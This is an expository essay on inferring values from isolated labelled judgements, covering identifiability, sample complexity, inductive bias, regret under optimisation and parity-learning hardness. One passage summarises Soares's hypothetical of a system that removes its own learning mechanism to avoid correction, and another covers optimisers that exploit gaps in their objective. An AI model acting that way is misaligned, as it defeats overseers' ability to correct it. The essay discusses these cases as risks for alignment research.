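# Inferring an unknown value function from isolated example judgements: identifiability and sample difficulty

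## The problem of learning values from single labelled cases

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person cares about from evidence such as their verdicts, choices or behaviour. Economists study a related problem called revealed preference, and psychologists study one called concept learning. The problem matters in artificial intelligence because people can often tell whether a particular outcome is good but find it very hard to write down a general rule that a machine could follow. In the simplest version of the problem, a judge labels one case at a time as acceptable or unacceptable and gives no reasons. A learner then tries to work out the judge's rule from the cases and verdicts.

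Suppose 20 yes/no features describe every case. One feature might record whether somebody gave consent, and another whether money changed hands, but the learner knows each feature only by its number, from 1 to 20. Here are six cases with the judge's verdicts.

| Case | Features present | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 4, 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19 | unacceptable |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 13, 14, 15, 18, 20 | acceptable |
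| 3 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 12, 17, 18, 20 | unacceptable |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6, 9, 10, 11, 13, 16, 19, 20 | unacceptable |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17, 20 | acceptable |
| 6 | 1, 6, 7, 10, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 | acceptable |

The judge accepts a case if and only if it has an odd number of the features 3, 7 and 12. The other 17 features make no difference. Of the three that matter, case 2 has only feature 3 and is accepted, case 1 has 3 and 12 and is rejected, and case 5 has all three and is accepted.

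Hardly anyone would infer this from the table, because the features that matter correlate only weakly with the verdicts, while an irrelevant one, feature 14, matches them perfectly. All three acceptable cases have feature 14 and none of the unacceptable ones do. Yet across all possible cases, the rule "acceptable if and only if feature 14 is present" agrees with the judge exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. Features 3 and 7 each occur in two acceptable cases and one unacceptable case, and feature 12 occurs in one acceptable case and two unacceptable ones. Over all 1,048,576 possible cases, even these weak correlations disappear. Half the cases with feature 3 are acceptable and so are half the cases without it, and knowing about features 3 and 7 together is no better. A pattern appears only when features 3, 7 and 12 are considered together.

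In what computer scientists call a parity rule, the verdict depends on whether an odd or even number of certain features is present, so adding or removing any one of them reverses it. Everyday morality has milder reversals. Taking a neighbour's car is wrong, the neighbour's permission makes it fine, and lying to get that permission makes it wrong again. The parity rule is a useful example, even if human values don't follow one, because it can be stated in one line but is very hard to detect from single labelled cases.

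People also find the judge's rule hard to learn. In a classic experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, participants learned to sort eight geometric objects, which differed in three yes/no features, into two groups. The hardest of the six groupings, known as Type VI, is the judge's rule without the 17 idle features. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, which describes a replication, suggests that people might learn Type VI best by memorising all eight objects. Memorising works for eight objects, but it doesn't help with a case that nobody has judged. The difficulty is partly a matter of vocabulary. *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* measures the length of a rule by counting its mentions of features and its uses of "and" and "or". On that count, "feature 3 and not feature 7" has length 3, while the judge's rule, written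 compactly in the same vocabulary, takes ten mentions and nine connectives, a length of 19. The rule is short only for someone who already has the phrase "an odd number of".

The judge's *value function* is the unknown rule that assigns a verdict, or in richer settings a number, to each case. Each line of the table is an *isolated judgement*, a verdict on one case (or one pair of options) given without reasons or any link to the other verdicts. The learner does not choose the cases, so it cannot take case 2, remove feature 3 and ask again. The *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate rules the learner considers. A learner that considers only rules of the form "feature so-and-so is present" will pick feature 14, drop it when a counterexample arrives, and never find the right rule, because that rule is not in the class.

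### Three questions

"Can the learner recover the rule?" runs together three questions whose answers can differ.

One question is whether unlimited data would determine the rule. If so, the rule is *identifiable*; if the data only narrow it down to a set of alternatives, it is *partially identifiable*. The 20-feature rule is identifiable when the judge eventually sees every kind of case, because any two different rules disagree about some case. But if feature 12 never occurs in the cases the judge sees, the rule "an odd number of features 3 and 7" always gives the correct verdict, and no number of such cases can distinguish it from the true rule.

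In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) illustrates his worry about such gaps with a machine-learning parable. A program learns to recognise photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them. It does very well on test pictures but fails on new ones because it has learned to detect brightness. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on a cloudy day and the pictures of empty woods on a sunny one. Soares then imagines teaching a system values from examples of happy people, rated highly, and suffering people, rated poorly. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. If the training set doesn't include a lifeless imitation of a happy person, the data can't rule out that generalisation.

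A separate question is *sample complexity*, the number of judgements needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the standard theory, in which a learner receives randomly drawn labelled cases and must, with high probability, produce a rule that errs on few future cases from the same source. When the set of candidate rules is finite, the number of judgements that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the set's size.

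A learner can sometimes identify a rule from very few judgements. Suppose it knows that the judge checks whether a case has an odd number of three particular features, but not which three of the 20 features these are. There are 1,140 ways to choose them. If each feature of a case is present or absent by an independent fair coin toss, every wrong candidate agrees with the judge on half of all cases, so each new judgement eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 17 judgements, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is below 1 percent.

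If the learner has no prior knowledge and must consider every possible rule on 20 binary features, a verdict on one case gives no information about any other. This is because for each rule that fits the data and accepts the next case, another fits equally well and rejects it. With unlimited data, the learner could still identify the rule, but only by seeing verdicts on all 1,048,576 possible cases.

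Even when the judgements single out one rule, finding it may take too long. Servedio remarks that hypotheses consistent with the data are powerful, "but they may be hard to come by". With 1,140 candidates, a computer can try them all. With 1,000 features, ten of which matter, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, too many to try one by one, although 85 random judgements would very probably rule out all but the right one. If the rule is a parity rule and the judge never errs, a computer can find it efficiently given more judgements, because each judgement is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination solves the system. This method fails if the judge errs at random on a fixed share of cases. Servedio reports that no efficient replacement is known and that researchers commonly believe none exists.

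The remedy depends on the problem. More judgements fix a shortage of judgements but don't help when a feature never occurs in the cases being judged, and a faster computer solves neither problem.

### Rewards, behaviour and comparisons

Much of the research on inferring values concerns sequences of actions, and its basic model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of reaching each state after an action, a *reward function* that assigns a number to each step, and a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

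A person walks along a corridor of five squares with a coffee machine on square 5. The state is the square the person stands on, the actions are a step left and a step right, and every step succeeds. The step onto square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the walk; all other steps earn 0. With a discount rate of 0.9, someone who starts on square 3 and walks right earns 0 for the first step and a discounted reward of 0.9 for the second. From square 1, the walk is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. The best policy is to step right on every square.

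In an MDP, the unknown value function is the reward function. Reinforcement learning, the field that looks for good policies given a reward function, instead uses "value function" to mean the expected discounted reward from following a policy from a given state onward. In the corridor, those values are 0.9 and 0.73. They follow from the rewards and are not the unknown rule.

In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), an observer watches a person walk right towards a coffee machine and tries to infer the person's reward function. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterises the whole set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. More than one function fits because a reward of 10 for reaching the coffee produces the same walk as a reward of 1. The observer also needs a theory of how rewards produce behaviour,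 which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They argue that no realistic behavioural model will ever be entirely correct. For example, a person who wanders left may dislike coffee, or may have forgotten where the machine is.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which engineers use to adjust language models, is closer to the judge and the six cases. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers first train a model to imitate answers that people wrote. They then show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, on the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores.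 Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Comparisons are attractive because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset called PRISM. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was more up to date, more cautious and more polite, but one comparison cannot show which of these qualities mattered. The problem is the same as with feature 14, except that many more features could mislead, because the language models that Liu and colleagues list represent a prompt and its answer with between 768 and 12,288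 numbers.

### A whole set of values, or enough for one task

A learner needs an explicit value function to act well in situations that no one has judged. If the same situations keep coming back, it can avoid most of this difficulty by storing the judge's verdicts or imitating the walker. Suppose a robot has copied the policy "step right", and builders then put a wall in front of square 5 and open a side passage to it from square 1. The robot would walk into the wall, whereas one with the right reward function could work out that it should now go left. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the motive for IRL, since a copied policy is tied to the surroundings in which it was copied, while a reward function can in principle carry over to new ones. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from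 humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

A learner can apply a wrong value function to new cases as easily as a correct one. A learner who settled on feature 14 and used it to judge a million new cases would get half of them wrong.

How much this matters depends on how far the learner has to generalise from the judged cases. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished two aims in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. *Ambitious value learning* seeks a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, in enough detail that a machine could keep pursuing them after the person's death. *Narrow value learning* seeks the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow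 value learning?* defines the narrow kind slightly differently, as producing the behaviour people want within some domain, whether or not the system represents any values explicitly. These domains range from one person's taste in food to their life goals. Shah counts most work on IRL as narrow.

In the 20-feature example, a task in which feature 12 never comes up is narrow, and the wrong rule "an odd number of features 3 and 7" gives the right verdict every time. Abbeel and Ng proved something similar for sequential tasks in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but the policy it produces scores close to the expert's under that function. The wrong rule is not enough for the ambitious aim, because feature 12 may turn up later and the verdict will depend on it.

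The judge in the example has a verdict ready for every case, but in ambitious value learning people may not. Christiano points out that people answer even simple questions inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and doubts that a unified "what I want" exists in many such matters. Shah adds that people have not yet developed criteria for judging really new situations. Neither problem would go away with unlimited data and computing power. In *What is ambitious value learning?* Shah assumes the learner has both, and can even observe people placed in simulated worlds with false memories. He then asks a question about identifiability alone, which is whether people's behaviour would define the right utility function.

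Christiano acknowledges an objection to the narrow aim, which is that a capable machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than humans can, and a system that only helps with today's subgoals leaves those plans unused. But he also thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it first appears to. "Remaining in effective control of my AI systems" is itself a fairly clear subgoal, and a machine could pursue it with all its ingenuity without settling any hard question of ethics. Such a machine could also keep asking the judge about new cases, including the first one with feature 12, provided that it recognises them as new.

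## How many rules fit the same judgements

A rule assigns one of two verdicts to each of the 1,048,576 possible cases, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with 315,653 digits. Each verdict on a new case halves the number of rules that fit, so 2^(1,048,576 − m) rules remain after m verdicts on different cases. The judge's six verdicts still leave 2^1,048,570 rules.

The rules that fit the judgements split evenly on every case the judge has not labelled. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone tastes six kinds and labels each as tasty or not. The other two kinds can be labelled in four ways. Whatever a learner predicts for them, it is right about both in one of the four, right about exactly one in two, and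 wrong about both in one. Averaged over the four ways, it gets half of its predictions wrong, and so does a learner that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds.

Computer scientists call results of this kind *no-free-lunch theorems*. The proof in the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) assigns the correct verdict on each case by coin toss. A learner that has seen at most half of the equally likely cases is then wrong half the time on the others, so its expected error is at least one quarter. Because this is an average over all possible rules, at least one rule must give the learner an error of a quarter or more.

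David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every rule equal weight in this average amounts to assuming that the judge tosses a coin for each case, so that past verdicts carry no information about future ones. They argue that Wolpert needs to justify this assumption and never does. They do accept a weaker claim: for every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. A learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a prior leaning towards some rules over others, which the verdicts themselves cannot provide.

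### A smaller class of rules

The crudest inductive bias is to limit the learner to a short list of candidate rules. Of the 1,140 parity rules on three features, 14 fit all six verdicts, including the judge's own rule and one that accepts a case if it has an odd number of the features 1, 7 and 15. If the learner allows parity rules on any set of features, 16,384 of the 1,048,576 candidates fit, including the rule that uses only feature 14.

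How many more judgements does the learner need? Servedio gives a general answer for finite hypothesis classes. Write H for the class and |H| for the number of rules in it. Let ε be the largest share of future cases that the learner is willing to get wrong, and δ the largest acceptable probability of missing that target. Suppose that the judge's rule is in H, that the judge never errs, and that the judged cases are independent draws from the same source as the future ones. Then any learner that returns a rule in H fitting all m judgements will meet its target if

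m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with the judge on one random case with probability below 1 − ε, and on all of m independent cases with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one agrees with all m judgements is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

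For an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the bound gives these numbers.

| Hypothesis class | Number of rules | Judgements that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| "Feature so-and-so is present" | 20 | 120 |
| Parity rules on three features | 1,140 | 201 |
| All parity rules | 1,048,576 | 338 |
| All rules | 2^1,048,576 | about 14.5 million |

The class of all parity rules is about 920 times as large as the class of three-feature ones, but learning it takes only 137 more judgements. Doubling the number of candidates adds about 14 judgements at this accuracy, whatever the size of the class. Servedio says that the number of judgements grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to specify any rule in the class. By this measure, even a very rich language can be learned from a manageable number of judgements, as long as its rules have short descriptions.

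With no restriction on the rule, the bound gives a sample size of about 14 times the number of cases. It is loose here. If all cases are equally common, about 2.4 million random judgements would cover 90 percent of them, and guessing the rest would bring the error to 5 percent. But this only memorises the judged cases, so the errors all fall on cases nobody has judged.

The bound for three-feature parities is 201 judgements, while 17 were enough when a fair coin toss decided each feature, because the bound has to cover every possible source of cases, including sources in which a wrong rule is almost right. If feature 12 occurs in 4 percent of cases, the rule "an odd number of features 3 and 7" errs on only those cases. A learner that considers all parity rules may still return this wrong rule after 338 judgements, because its error is within the learner's target.

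The class of 20 single-feature rules needs the fewest judgements in the table, but the judge's rule isn't in it, so the guarantee doesn't apply. When fair coin tosses decide the features, more data can only help the learner choose among equally useless candidates. Sterkenburg (2023) describes the trade-off in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. A small class limits how much worse the learner's choice can be than the best rule in the class, but that best rule may be poor.

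With enough data, a learner can at least detect that no rule in its class fits well. With 335 judgements on such random cases, there is a 95 percent chance that every one of the 20 single-feature rules will have an error of at least 40 percent on the data. Six judgements are far too few for this. The chance that at least one of 20 features will match all six verdicts by luck is about 27 percent, so feature 14's match was not very surprising.

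If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner can only look for one that is nearly as good as the best available. The number of judgements needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the permitted error ε takes four times as many.

Many plausible value functions contain adjustable numbers, such as the weight of honesty against kindness, so a class of them can be infinite. The logarithm of its size is then useless, and theorists instead use the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For all parity rules on 20 features, it is 20. The VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable numbers. Sterkenburg gives the example of rules that accept a number x according to the sign of sin(αx). Their only adjustable number is α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which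 some α reproduces any given labelling. Even a short formula with one adjustable number can therefore fit every possible set of judgements about those points.

### Preferring short rules

A learner that considers only three-feature parities will fail if the judge counts ten features. It can avoid this risk by keeping all the candidates and preferring the shorter ones. Wilson (2025) calls this preference a *soft inductive bias* in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and recommends it over strict limits on which rules the learner considers.

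To do this, the learner gives each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with weights that add up to at most 1. In the proof above, every rule had the same share of the permitted failure probability, δ/|H|. Now rule h gets the share δP(h), and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln |H| in the bound. The learner returns the rule with the largest weight among those that fit the judgements. The judge's rule always fits, so the returned rule has at least as much weight, and the weight of the judge's rule determines how many judgements suffice.

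Suppose the learner divides a total weight of 1 equally among the 21 possible sizes of a parity rule, from no features to 20, and then equally among the rules of each size. A three-feature rule gets a weight of 1/23,940, and 262 judgements suffice to learn it. A ten-feature rule gets 1/3,879,876, and 364 suffice. If all parity rules had equal weight, 338 would suffice for either. Weighting by size therefore saves 76 judgements if the judge's rule has three features and requires 26 more if it has ten. The saving is modest because the class of parity rules is small. In the class of all rules, a learner that gives every rule equal weight can only memorise the judgements it has seen, and unequal weights of this kind make learning possible.

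Wilson illustrates the advantage by fitting three data sets of differing complexity with a quadratic, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that increased with the order of each term. The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed the others on every problem at every sample size. He argues that large neural networks work in a similar way. They can represent almost anything, but training tends to find solutions that compress well. A bound based on compressed size therefore gives informative guarantees even for models with billions of parameters. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that the probability of a network representing a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. This uneven distribution takes the place of a finite hypothesis class in the bounds.

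Short rules do well in these theorems because there are few of them. The theorems don't imply that short rules are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who noticed in 1978 that the guarantee depends on the number of rules and not on their nature. A list of 1,140 extremely complicated rules would also need only 201 judgements, provided that the judge's rule was on it.

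Sterkenburg (2026) defends a more limited case for simplicity in a later paper with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. To get a guarantee over a very large class of rules, a learner has to divide it into smaller classes and accept a somewhat worse fit to use a rule from a simpler class. The guarantee is relative to that division, and no theorem determines which division to use. The learner has to choose it before seeing the data. Otherwise it could take any rule that fits the judge's six verdicts and declare that rule the simplest.

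A preference for rules with fewer features can mislead a learner when judgements are few. Of the parity rules that fit the six verdicts, fourteen use three features, three use two, and one uses only feature 14. A learner with this preference will choose the one-feature rule, and it needs more verdicts before the preference helps.

### Short in which language?

The learner also has to decide what counts as short. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this difficulty famous with an invented colour word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some fixed future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

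"Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition contains a date, but "green" would seem contrived to someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours. That person would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Neither language is inherently shorter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that the paradox points to the need to distinguish predicates that support generalisation from those that don't.

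The same trick works on the judge's 20 features. We can define a new feature, Q, that is present when a case has an odd number of the features 3, 7 and 12, then describe every case by Q instead of feature 3 and keep the other 19 features. This loses no information, because feature 3 is present exactly when an odd number of Q, 7 and 12 are. In the new description, the judge's rule is "Q is present", while the rule "feature 3 is present", previously as short as a rule can be, becomes a three-feature parity. A learner that prefers short rules would therefore need fewer judgements to find the judge's rule in the new description than in the old one, although the cases and verdicts are identical.

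Computer scientists have looked for a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the language. The best-known candidate, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in the new language can begin with a translator for the old one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that this constant can still matter. For two fixed languages, it matters less as the object grows longer, but for a given object, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference arbitrarily large.

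Under the bound, at 5 percent error, each extra bit of description adds about 14 judgements, so a translator of 1,000 bits could add nearly 14,000. That increase is negligible for a learner with billions of examples but matters for one that depends on a person to judge cases.

A preference for short rules is even more doubtful for human values. Soares cites the thesis that values are complex (no simple principle generates all their components) and fragile (leaving out one component could destroy most of the value). If that is right, a preference for short rules will favour rules that leave something out, at least if the rules are written in physical or pixel-level terms. A good rule might be much shorter in a language that already has words for consent, promise and cruelty. Whether a learner can obtain such a language, perhaps from a model trained on human writing, is a question about prior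 knowledge.

Soares also points out that a learner may change the concepts it uses to describe the world partway through learning. He imagines programmers who train a system to make diamond by labelling outcomes with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the system adopts a better theory, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it no longer finds any "carbon atoms" in its model of the world, the labels refer to nothing, and the system may become indifferent between almost all outcomes. It would have to work out that by "carbon atom" the programmers meant a nucleus with six protons.

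### Exceptions that almost never come up

A learner can be right nearly all the time and still have the wrong rule. Suppose the judge follows the parity rule except in one kind of case, which turns up once in 10,000 judgements on average. The probability that m random judgements include no exception is 0.9999^m, so the learner needs about 30,000 judgements for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

A learner that never sees the exception will still be right on 99.99 percent of cases, well above its 95 percent target, and a test on 1,000 fresh cases would most likely find no mistakes. Even seeing the exception once may not be enough, because one surprising verdict doesn't show which features of the case produced it. A learner that allows for slips by the judge might also reasonably treat the verdict as a slip.

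Ruling out every rare "corner case" may require seeing every possible case, which Servedio gives as a reason why the standard theory requires only approximately correct rules. That compromise is sensible for a program that sorts photographs, where all mistakes are about equally serious. But in ethics, how often a situation arises has little to do with how much depends on it. A rule for doctors that was wrong only about patients who cannot speak for themselves might have a very low average error in an ordinary clinic.

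In a research agenda on aligning machine-learning systems, Taylor et al. (2016) seek guarantees much stronger than low average error, of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." Such a guarantee requires either a class of rules without rare exceptions or a system that can tell when the data leave a verdict open and ask about it, because random judgements alone can't provide it, however many there are.

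### Learning values from labelled outcomes

Soares considers whether a very capable system could learn human values by induction from labelled examples. He compares this to image recognition, where nobody can precisely define a cat in terms of pixels, but a program can learn to recognise cats from labelled pictures. The system could build a model of the world, use it to predict the outcomes of its possible actions, and rate each outcome. Labelled examples would adjust the ratings, and the system would take the action with the best-rated outcome.

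The lack of examples showing lifeless imitations of happy people is one instance of his wider worry that the training data may not vary along some relevant dimension. He describes outcomes along three dimensions: the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. In almost all human experience, these objects are people about two metres tall, with the moral worth of people, so examples from ordinary life hardly vary in size or moral worth. A system could learn from them that only the number matters.

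A larger sample helps little if a feature never occurs in it. If feature 12 never occurs in the judged cases, half of all possible cases stay unlabelled. Even if the judge labels all of the other 524,288 cases, 2^524,288 rules still fit. Restricting the class of rules greatly reduces this number but can still leave more than one. If the learner considers only parity rules, two fit, the judge's rule and the same rule without feature 12. If ten features never occur, 1,024 parity rules fit.

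As long as the system meets only familiar cases, the surviving rules agree and the gap does no harm. Problems arise when the system searches for the best outcome it can bring about. Soares observes that the number of happy-looking objects is highest when the objects are very small, and that the smallest things able to imitate happiness have little moral worth. A system that maximises only the number would favour them. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that an optimiser whose objective leaves out some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

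This argument is informal. Soares supports it with an analogy to linear programming, where the optimum, if there is one, always lies at a corner of the permitted region. He also gives a real example, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm in 2002 to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines instead of an ordinary oscillator, and no one had thought of reception as a relevant dimension.

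Adding the missing examples later may also be difficult. In Soares's scenario, a system that already rates lifeless imitations highly can predict that further training would lower those ratings. If it can modify itself, the action whose outcome it rates highest may be to remove its own learning mechanism.

### From low error to high regret

Regret is the value lost by acting on a learned value function instead of the true one. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues prove that in reinforcement learning, low error on the data distribution does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. A similar argument for a single choice from a list of options takes only a few lines.

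Suppose every option has a true value between 0 and 1, and a model trained on examples estimates these values on the same scale. Let ε now be the average size of the model's error, with each option counted as often as it occurs in the training data. The system chooses the option with the highest estimate. Its regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the one it chooses.

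A model can have an average error below ε and still lead the system to choose a worthless option. This happens if the option makes up less than a share ε of the training data and the model estimates its value as 1, while estimating every other option perfectly. If the best option is worth 0.9, the system will choose the worthless one and have a regret of 0.9, the largest possible. This requires only a bad option that is rare enough in the data, and a long list almost always has one. Among 100 worthless options, at least one must make up 1 percent of the data or less, so an average error of 1 percent can never rule out this outcome.

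The argument shows that a disastrous model can pass the test, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Still, choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options that the model overrates, so it gives a biased sample of the model's errors.

Low error does guarantee low regret when the data cover every option well enough. Let p be the share of the data made up by the least common option. The system chooses another option over the best one only if the model overrates its choice, underrates the best option, or both, by enough to close the gap between their true values. That gap is the regret, so the regret is at most the sum of the two errors. Each of the two options makes up at least a share p of the data, so the sum of their errors, and therefore the regret, is at most ε/p.

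If the options are the 1,048,576 cases and all are equally common, this guarantee keeps the regret below 0.05 only when the average error is below about one in 21 million. There is no guarantee for options that never occur in the data, because their p is zero.

A well-chosen hypothesis class can make up for examples that cover few of the possible cases. When cases are drawn by fair coin tosses, any wrong parity rule errs on half of them. A learner that considers only parity rules and finds one with an error rate below one half has therefore found the judge's exact rule, and its regret is zero on every case, including unseen ones. Twenty-five random judgements are enough to find the rule with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee assumes that the class contains the right rule and no rule that is almost right, which is a strong assumption about anyone's values.

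The system can also optimise less hard, as the penalty in RLHF makes it do. In the single-choice setting, a system under the usual form of this penalty chooses at random, and the penalty multiplies each option's old probability by a factor that grows with the option's estimate. If β is the strength of the penalty and estimates lie between 0 and 1, no option becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. So when the training data come from the old behaviour, the average error over the new choices is at most e^(1/β) times ε.

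With β = 1, an average error of 0.01 in the model's value estimates can grow to an average of at most 0.027 on the choices the system makes. With β = 0.1, the error can grow by a factor of about 22,000, so the bound is uninformative. A strong penalty keeps the estimates trustworthy by keeping the system close to its earlier behaviour, but this also limits how much the system can improve.

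## Simple rules that are hard to find by computation

The guarantees for small classes of rules apply to any learner that returns a rule fitting the judgements, but they don't cover how the learner finds one. For parity rules, how hard the rule is to find depends almost entirely on whether the judge ever makes a mistake.

### Solving for a parity rule

Cases 1 and 2 from the judge's table can be combined into a new case that has every feature found in exactly one of them. The shared features 3, 8, 13 and 15 cancel out, which leaves 1, 2, 4, 5, 9, 10, 12, 14, 17, 18, 19 and 20. With 1 for "acceptable", 0 for "unacceptable" and 1 + 1 = 0, the verdicts on cases 1 and 2 add up to 0 + 1 = 1, so every parity rule that fits both must accept the new case. The judge's rule also accepts it, because it has feature 12 but neither 3 nor 7, so the learner has a correct verdict on a case that nobody judged.

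Gaussian elimination keeps adding cases in this way until only single-feature cases remain. The verdict on the case with only feature 12 shows whether feature 12 matters. With n features, this requires n judged cases, none of which is a sum of others, and n + 10 random cases include such a set more than 99.9 percent of the time. For 1,000 features, the learner needs about 1,010 judgements and roughly a billion simple steps, which take a computer about a second.

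Suppose instead that the judge gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random. The sum of two verdicts is right if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82 percent of the time. If each verdict is wrong with probability η, the sum of s verdicts is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s,

as Blum, Kalai and Wasserman prove in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. With η = 0.1, a sum of ten verdicts is right 55 percent of the time and a sum of 20 is right 50.6 percent of the time. On 1,000 features, elimination typically adds about 500 verdicts to isolate a single feature. The result then beats a coin toss by about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹, and a majority vote would need something like 10⁹⁷ repetitions to detect so small an advantage.

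The learner could also look for a batch of 1,000 judgements with no errors, but the chance that any given batch has none is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If the judge errs only once in 1,000 verdicts on average, more than a third of batches are error-free, so the learner can solve a few batches and test each answer on fresh judgements. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* that the best methods using a modest number of judgements take time 2^O(ηn), which is exponential in ηn, the expected number of errors among n verdicts.

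### Enough judgements, too many candidates

Even with errors, the judgements can identify the rule in principle. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 features matter. Picking one rule out of 2.6 × 10²³ takes about 78 bits. By Shannon's formula, a judgement with a 10 percent error rate carries 0.53 bits, so roughly 150 judgements carry enough information. With 200, the right rule will disagree with about 20 of the judgements and a typical wrong rule with about 100. The chance that some wrong rule fits the judgements as well as the right one is below 5 percent.

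To use this information, the learner has to find the rule that best fits the example judgements. The table shows how long it would take to try every candidate rule at a billion per second.

| Features that matter, out of 1,000 | Candidates | Judgements needed in principle | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 36 | under a millisecond |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 51 | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 81 | 2.3 hours |
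| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 147 | 8 million years |
| 20 | 3.4 × 10⁴¹ | 260 | 10²⁵ years |

Going from two features to 20 multiplies the judgements by about seven, while the search goes from trivial to hopeless.

Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but it still grows with k, the number of features the rule depends on. Dachman-Soled, Gong and colleagues report that earlier algorithms for parities on k of n features took time n^(ck), with c a constant below 1. For any rule that depends on k features, the fastest algorithm in Servedio's survey takes time n^(0.6k) when the verdicts are error-free and fair coin tosses set each feature of a case. With ten features out of 1,000, that is 10¹⁸ steps if we ignore constant factors, or about 30 years at a billion steps a second.

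### No credit for being nearly right

Searches in large spaces usually succeed because a partly correct answer does better than a wholly wrong one, so the searcher can improve it gradually. With parity rules, a partly correct answer may do no better. When fair coin tosses decide the features, a rule with nine of the ten right features and one wrong one errs on half of all cases, the same as a rule with none of the right features.

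Michael Kearns turned this observation into a theorem about a large family of learners. In his *statistical query* model, the learner asks for averages, such as how often a case has feature 1 and is acceptable, instead of seeing individual judgements. Each answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ, which takes about 1/τ² judgements to achieve. Servedio notes that most known learning algorithms have versions that use only such averages. Kearns also proved that any efficient learner of this kind can cope with random errors at any rate below one half, because it can correct its averages for the errors.

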